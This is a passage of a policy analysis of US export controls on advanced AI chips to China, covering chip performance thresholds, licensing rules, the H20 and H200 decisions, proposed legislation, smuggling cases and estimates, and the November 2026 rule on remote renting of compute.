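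Chip designers reduce whatever the rule measures and keep the other features customers value. Nvidia reduced link speed in 2022 and arithmetic performance in 2023, each time keeping the feature the rule did not restrict. When choosing a measure, regulators should therefore consider the best chip that could be built just below the limit, and whether they could accept China buying a million of them.

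### A fixed limit or a moving one

A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. When BIS chose 4,800 in 2022, the H100 scored a little over three times that, and the B200 now scores 7.5 times the limit. Nvidia's preliminary specification for the generation after Blackwell lists 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 140,000, or 29 times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip held at a fixed limit falls behind the frontier by a factor of 11 in five years.

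A fixed performance limit suits a government that fears a particular capability, because a chip that could help design a weapon in 2022 can still do so in 2026. It also gives companies a stable rule to plan around. But the limit becomes a problem when ordinary products reach it, and the control protects nothing once foreign suppliers pass it.

Both happened to the American limits on computer exports in the 1990s. From 1996, the United States sorted countries into tiers and measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For China, Russia, India and others in the third tier, a seller needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 if it was military. The government then raised the limits again and again:

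| Date of decision | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Cheap microprocessors drove the civilian limit up 27-fold in six years and the military limit up 95-fold. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough for the government to class it as a weapon. BIS later replaced MTOPS with another unit and kept raising the limit. The 2023 chip rule mentions an increase from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops" for whole computers.

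The comparison with the 1990s is inexact because many companies could then build a fast computer from parts on open sale, whereas AI chips depend on a few factories and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Consumer products put less pressure on today's limit, and the exemption for chips outside data centres relieves some of that pressure. Still, a regulator that sets a fixed number should expect to revise it, and repeated revisions under commercial pressure can make the limit's purpose unclear.

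The alternative is to set the limit relative to the most advanced chips, for instance at a fixed fraction of the performance of the best chip on sale in the United States. This would preserve a relative lead and exempt obsolete chips, which suits a government that wants sales of older chips to continue. But the limit would rise with each new Nvidia generation, allowing more powerful chips to be sold to China even if no official had judged them safe to sell.

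American policy has ended up between the two. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) cited press reports in October 2023 that BIS would update its rules at least once a year, but the January 2025 version kept the same TPP and density cut-offs. Washington later allowed exports of better chips by changing the licensing policy for chips above the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, and that allowing H200 exports cut the ratio to 3.54.

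### A limit per chip or per cluster

An exporter can use a datasheet to check whether a chip meets a per-chip limit, without knowing what else the buyer has bought. But developers train models on clusters, so a buyer who can't get one H100 can try to use seven H20s instead. The limit then raises the cost of computing power more than it blocks access. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 provides only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. For a buyer who can obtain, power and connect as many chips as it wants, these ratios describe the handicap better than the per-chip TPP ratios of 23.6 and 3.54.

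A limit on the whole cluster comes closer to what the government cares about. The October 2022 rule sets one by restricting supplies for any Chinese "supercomputer" capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The H20 has almost no 64-bit capacity, but about 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit figure. Such rules are awkward to write, and an operator might avoid this one by spreading the machines over a larger space. Sellers also have to find out what the customer already owns and whether several small customers are really one.

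Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, reached a similar conclusion about the computer controls in December 2000. It judged them ineffective because they applied to single machines, and buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a more powerful one. A per-chip limit works somewhat better for AI because the density measure makes small chips less useful for evading it and large clusters need fast links. Governments can also combine per-chip limits with limits on total computing power, as the United States now does with its limit on rented compute.

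### Adding memory and networking

The H20 is the best argument for measuring memory bandwidth as well. In April 2025, Washington began to require licences for it and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The January 2026 band also includes a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s. This limit excludes no chip in the table that passes on TPP, but it would exclude a future chip like the H20 that combined modest computing performance with the 22,000 GB/s memory of Nvidia's next generation.

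A memory limit should also take longer to become outdated. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, growing less than half as fast as processing speed. Governments can also control memory at an earlier stage, before it is packaged with a processor. The December 2024 rule restricts separate HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which mainly hurts Chinese companies that want to attach foreign memory to their own processors. The rule exempts stacks already packaged with a processor, so it doesn't cover a finished H20.

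Networking is harder to judge. The H800 showed that good engineers can work around slow links, and a limit on link speed alone still allows the export of a powerful chip. Link speed makes more sense as an additional ground for control than as a condition a chip must meet before controls apply.

Every added criterion makes the rule harder to follow. One company complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version, and another asked whether it covered network routers and switches. BIS replied that it did not intend to control telecommunications equipment, and it simplified the calculation in 2023. The definitions must also be precise, because a designer could connect memory through a link and argue that the traffic was neither memory bandwidth nor link bandwidth. The January 2026 rule prevents this by counting any traffic with memory as memory bandwidth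 unless the maker has already included it in the link speed. But the rule only requires applicants to report link speed and sets no maximum for it, so a maker could still avoid the limit on some memory traffic by counting it as link speed.

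## Deciding who gets a licence and on what terms

The performance limit determines which chips need a licence. Officials then decide which buyers get one. They can base the decision on the country where the chips will go, the location of the buyer's headquarters, the identity of the buyer or the quantity ordered. American rules have used all of these tests since 2022, usually in combination.

### How to sort buyers

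The destination country is the easiest thing to check because it appears on the shipping papers. But a destination test treats every buyer in a country alike, and a Chinese company can pass it by ordering through a subsidiary in a country where chips can be sent without a licence. A headquarters test prevents this because it depends on where the parent company is based, wherever the chips go. The seller then has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, which is difficult if the owner hides behind shell companies.

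Officials learn the most by vetting customers one at a time, including who will use the chips and how well the operator guards the site. This also takes the most staff, so it is more practical for a few dozen large data-centre operators than for thousands of universities and small firms. A quantity limit can spare small buyers this vetting, since a hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model. The limit works only if someone adds up purchases from different sellers and notices when a large buyer poses as many small ones.

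### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration used all four tests in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. It also covered, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training). Exceptions removed the licence requirement for many buyers.

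Companies in eighteen partner countries and territories, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could still buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Both the data centre and the company's headquarters had to be in the United States or a partner country, so an Indian company's data centre in London would not have qualified. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Buyers in the rest of the world could get chips by several routes, each with its own limit:

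| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 as a whole | 50,000 |
| Trusted operator approved for one country | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Trusted operator approved worldwide | 7% of the company's total computing power in any one of these countries, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

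Only companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could apply for worldwide approval, and American ones had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. Vetted companies would have had to meet strict security standards. In return, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained, their chips did not count towards the cap of the country where they installed them. In Malaysia, for instance, all the unvetted buyers together could have obtained about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences, while a single vetted Malaysian company could have had 320,000 by 2027. The low cap was partly meant to push companies to accept vetting. A government could also double its country's cap by giving Washington security assurances.

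BIS set the allowance for nationally approved operators about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The rule thus aimed to keep frontier training in the United States and partner countries, as well as to keep chips out of China, which explains why it restricted buyers nobody suspected of smuggling.

The quantity limits had weak points. Thirty separate buyers using the small-order exception in full could have received as many chips in one year as the country cap allowed in three. BIS relied on each buyer to certify how much it had already bought from all sellers. The cap was also fixed in TPP, so it allowed fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. It covered 50,000 H100s but only about 22,000 B200s.

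The rule never took practical effect because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS itself said that the rule burdened companies and did damage by treating dozens of countries as second-tier. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were outside the partner group. A German company could have bought freely, while a Polish one in the same European single market would have faced a cap.

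The administration promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exception, the trusted-operator programme and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture or store them.

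The new rules bring back several of the old tests in narrower form. The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if suppliers report their shipments monthly. Holland & Knight describe a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new limit on compute rented to Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import as a small order.

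### The H20 and H200 decisions

Licensing of sales to China changed even more abruptly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, and Nvidia wrote off orders it no longer expected to fill. American negotiators insisted at the time that the chip was not part of their trade talks with Beijing. Three months later the government told Nvidia it would approve licences, and gave AMD a similar assurance about its MI308.

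Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). China had agreed in those talks to release more rare earths. Bessent's remark made it harder for Washington to present the restriction as purely a security measure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records concern in Congress about negotiating the terms of export controls with China.

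Under terms Trump set in August 2025, the government would take 15% of the revenue from licensed sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The terms applied to the H20 and the MI308. No published regulation required the payment, as Nvidia told investors that month. Nvidia sold few H20s in the following months, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases.

On 8 December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Trump argued the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

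John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, disputed part of the reasoning behind the decision, which press reports had linked to Huawei's progress. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote in a letter that Huawei had made those gains with components bought illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip, made entirely in China, to be worse. If so, the administration was relaxing the controls just as they were starting to work.

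### An H200 application, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud provider. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, the application gets case-by-case review only if Nvidia supplies the required certifications and supporting data. Otherwise officials start from a presumption of denial.

Nvidia first gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explains any change in the specification since launch. It also reports how many it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States.

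The applicant must supply data to support its certification that the sale will not lengthen waits or use up factory capacity for American buyers. The condition on waiting times covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, so a queue for Blackwells could in principle block a sale of H200s. The House Select Committee on China (2026) warned in a letter that a worldwide memory shortage, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had confirmed, might make the supply condition impossible to meet. BIS still approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips within months, which suggests that it did not read the condition so strictly.

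The next requirement caps total exports of a model to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for domestic use since the model's launch, measured in total processing performance (TPP). If American customers had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000. The volume cap is looser than it sounds because sales from 2024 count towards the American total, even though American buyers have since moved to newer chips. It applies to each model separately, so it does not limit China's total compute.

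Nvidia must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and that no company on the Entity List is party to the sale. The Chinese cloud provider must describe how it screens its clients and guards the building. Nvidia must pass on a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. That could include most of a Chinese cloud provider's clients. The provider needs permission from BIS to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed.

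Promises about how a Chinese provider will use its chips are the hardest licence terms to check, because BIS can verify American sales figures from company records but cannot observe how the chips are used.

An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they are exported. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample it chooses, and it certifies that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia stated. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Case-by-case review is then suspended for exporters who use that laboratory until they name another. The test guards against mislabelled or improved chips but does not check the buyer.

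A complete application guarantees only a review, and BIS and other agencies may still refuse it. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

### The 25% charge

The January 2026 rule does not mention the payment that Trump announced. The government collects it through an import tariff, which Trump imposed the same month under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the laboratory has to test it in the United States. A chip bound for China therefore enters the United States first, and the importer owes 25% of the chip's declared value at the border.

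Nvidia has to route its chips for China through the United States, because case-by-case review covers only exports from there and chips shipped directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. Chips imported for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes the government's share as up to 25% of revenue, but a tariff on declared value may not equal exactly that share of revenue.

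The method is roundabout for legal reasons. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo instead of the cost of the service. A percentage of export revenue is open to the same objection. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Both problems applied to the 15% arrangement for the H20. The best defence of the arrangement was that the companies had agreed to pay.

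A tariff avoids the ban on fees and is formally a tax on imports. Critics can argue that it is in effect an export tax, since the government requires chips bound for Chinese buyers to pass through the United States and exempts most of the chips that stay. The government's best answer is that the duty is due when foreign-made goods arrive, before their export from the United States begins. A court might accept that, but it would have to decide whether a chip already sold to a customer in China was ever really an import. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious companies to bring such a case, but they have little reason to sue the government that grants their licences.

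The 25% charge also weakens the strategic case for selling if the aim is to keep Chinese developers using American chips, because it raises the price of an H200 relative to a Huawei chip or reduces the profit that Nvidia could spend on research.

### Large approvals and small deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of the applications for China. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, in 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

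Those chips would amount to at least 880,000 H100e. That is about half of China's expected stock at the end of 2026 under the lower IFP-based estimate, and about a fifth under the higher one. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

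The approvals were possible because that list mainly restricts contracts with the Pentagon and does not in itself bar export licences. The January 2026 rule applies a separate test, excluding "military end users" as the export regulations define them. The records also raised doubts about the customer checks. Mast said two other companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake, and *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at their addresses.

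Yet hardly any of the chips arrived. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped as of May. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 deliveries had begun but were "very few". Nvidia had hoped to start deliveries before mid-February and expected to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips for the first orders. By November it had stopped shipping H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

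A licence permits a sale up to a stated quantity but does not require anyone to buy or sell. Because Beijing discouraged purchases, Chinese companies could hold approvals they were unable or unwilling to use. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that the process had taken more than half a year. Testing and the tariff added steps between approval and delivery, and a buyer that might wait months for an old chip had reason to look elsewhere.

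Applicants also had an incentive to ask for more than they expected to sell. A company loses little if it doesn't use a licence, but one that waits for Beijing to relent before applying will fall behind its competitors. The Diffusion Rule would have discouraged such applications by requiring a purchase order or firm contract for the actual quantity and by making licences generally expire after a year. The certifications in the January 2026 rule do not include a purchase order.

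The approvals are a poor measure of how much compute China gained, but a better measure of how much BIS was willing to let it have. If Beijing had encouraged purchases in the spring of 2026, most of the remaining obstacles would have been commercial.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

The AI Overwatch Act would take some of these choices away from BIS. Mast (2026) proposed a detailed version in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would write the licence requirement for China and several other countries into law. It would also divide data-centre chips into those for which BIS must always refuse a licence and those it may license after telling Congress.

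BIS would have to refuse a licence for any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes Nvidia's Blackwells. The same would apply to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds much lower limits, starting at a TPP of 4,800 for the most powerful, so Nvidia could not get around the ban with a new chip just below 21,000. The H200 and MI325X would stay eligible for a licence. So would the H20, which falls under the bill because of its memory bandwidth.

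BIS would have to send the application and proposed licence for an eligible chip to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days if it submitted them during most of the summer. It would have to name the buyer and quantity and certify that the buyer would not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply or the American lead in total computing power. If Congress passed a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days, BIS could not issue the licence.

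The procedure is modelled on the review of large arms sales, and that precedent suggests Congress would rarely stop a sale. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way. The review would be more useful for informing lawmakers, who would have learned about the 150,000 chips for Tencent before the approval instead of months later.

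Two other clauses in Mast's version would have had a larger immediate effect. One would have cancelled every existing licence for these chips to China, including the unused approvals for H200s. The other would have made BIS refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy. The amendment set no deadline for that strategy, so the administration could have controlled how long the freeze lasted.

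The bill would also revive an idea from the Diffusion Rule. It would let American companies that BIS designates as trusted put chips in their own data centres in most foreign countries without a licence, if they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and meet security and ownership rules. Later drafting added limits on Chinese remote access to chips abroad, a change that The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes to the White House.

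Accounts of the latest version differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December 2026, call it permanent, while Eastland reported on 4 December that it would run for at least 18 months. In the June text the ban had no end date, but BIS could change the technical definition of a banned chip two years after submitting the strategy, if a majority of the other agencies on its export committee agreed. The latest version might contain a similar clause with a shorter wait, which would explain both descriptions. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December.

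## Stopping smuggling and the renting of chips abroad

Licence terms bind only the sellers who apply for a licence, and Chinese developers have obtained much of their American computing power from chips not licensed for their use. Some of these chips reached China by diversion, which means they were sold legally and then passed on to a buyer or country that was not allowed to receive them. Others stayed in countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese companies rented them remotely. Diversion broke American law, while most companies took renting to be legal until November 2026. A government needs different methods for each, because an inspector may notice that smuggled servers are missing, but rented servers are still where their owner said they would be.

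### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from the Californian company Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the accused as Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers, but not all, ended up in China, including at least $510 million worth sent in a few weeks of spring 2025.

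Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang is a fugitive, and the charges against him and Liaw remain allegations.

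Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation. It has since cut ties with all three men, and in August it said that an independent inquiry had found no knowledge of the scheme among its current senior executives.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, came under suspicion partly because it had imported more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove the chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not counted.

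Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Reuters. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 amid a scandal linked to Megaspeed. Later that month, on 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist, The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports. American and Singaporean authorities were still investigating Megaspeed in late November.

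The Megaspeed affair also involves renting. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If so, Alibaba was using chips that had never gone to China. YTL rejects the newspaper's account and says that its services comply with local and American rules.

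Most other known cases are far smaller, ranging from a student with six chips to a few schemes involving thousands. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a pending case in which prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand.

### Estimating what nobody has caught

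Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute at the time and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, not rented compute.

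Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points. For the first estimate, it added up the allegations made in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Super Micro's servers accounted for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for about 111,000, so two unproven cases make up 89% of the total.

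The calculation then has this form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Epoch AI estimated the share of chips that reached China by applying a general discount of about 20% for false or exaggerated reports, plus a separate discount for each case. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers were diverted, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were. It used a median of 25% for the share of smuggled chips that came to light, or four smuggled chips for every one detected. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

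Little direct evidence supports the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of other crimes, which suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but its estimate still ranges widely, from 10% to 80% in the main text (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end).

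The assumed detection rate explains most of the uncertainty about how many chips were diverted. A median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25% imply that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China. If the authorities and the press had found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 165,000, and if they had found 10%, it would be 1.3 million. More indictments would not resolve this uncertainty, since a new case could mean that smuggling is more common than people thought or that investigators have become better at finding it.

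The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, which it put at between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and it used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth to the total for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

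Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. They are not fully independent, because five of the cases involve both diversion and resale, and both estimates rely heavily on what journalists found. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker support for the 660,000 figure than it may seem.

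Two earlier estimates are lower. One, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. The other, by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, extends their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
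| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

For the two years together, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e figure is 47% higher, so much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, citing a *Financial Times* investigation that found the B200 to be the most sought-after chip on the black market. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate, so an error in the CNAS assumptions about dealers would affect all three estimates.

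Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled. Washington's halt to H20 sales in April 2025 probably encouraged smuggling, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in the following three months. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. Since then, Washington has approved H200 sales to China and investigators have disrupted several large smuggling operations. Both should reduce smuggling, but Beijing has kept most of the legal chips out.

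### The November 2026 rule

Before the rule, American policy on renting was unclear. In October 2023 BIS prohibited sellers from sending advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips whose computing power such a company would rent. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS's narrower guidance of May 2025 warned that training AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Cloud providers concluded that ordinary commercial renting was allowed, and built data centres across Southeast Asia to supply it.

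The new rule, which BIS says was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under its main test, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case. The rule has no general licence exceptions for such sales, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

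The usual translation into about 750 H100s comes from dividing the limit by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can thus rent out 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the limit. It takes fewer of the faster chips to reach the limit. 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough, and so are four 72-chip racks of B300s. Nvidia's next generation has a preliminary TPP of 140,000, so 86 of those chips would exceed the limit.

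The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a large model. The few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used would have exceeded it several times over. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", including sites with only a digital connection. The rule also covers a company outside China that trains models on behalf of a Chinese one. But it concerns exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not by its terms apply to chips that a Chinese company rents in a data centre inside the United States.

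A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exemption for data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on social media. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify, and the supplier must file information with BIS. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless use of GPUs, but it will be hard to check, because a GPU that ranks videos could also train a language model, and an outside observer would have trouble telling which it was doing.

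Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies and want to continue must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November 2026. Otherwise, they face restrictions on future exports to the operators themselves. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman suggests that the 12 million TPP limit is a sensible guide. According to Nvidia, BIS took more than half a year over the H200 approvals for China, so some well-prepared applicants could still miss the deadline.

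To curb smuggling, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion. Officials will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They can add countries to the list later.

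The exemption for American-owned buyers gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. Their suppliers must file monthly reports listing recipients, destinations and quantities, which should give BIS the running record it has lacked of most large shipments to the region. The exemption is based on the assumption that an American parent company makes diversion unlikely. Ownership is a fair guide to who will operate a data centre but a poor one to who its tenants will be, so these buyers are still subject to the worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies.

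BIS maintains that much of the renting was already illegal. It now reads the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule as covering any data centre whose main user is a Chinese company, with a 50% test. Commentators in the National Law Review are openly sarcastic about this reading, and the record supports them. It would have been odd to publish the May 2025 guidance if most of the business had already been unlawful for eighteen months. The reading also affects past conduct, because the government has five years to bring a case. A cloud provider that followed the common interpretation in 2024 can't be sure whether BIS will treat it as a violator.

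### The first weeks in Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026. Shares in companies that serve the sector fell on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

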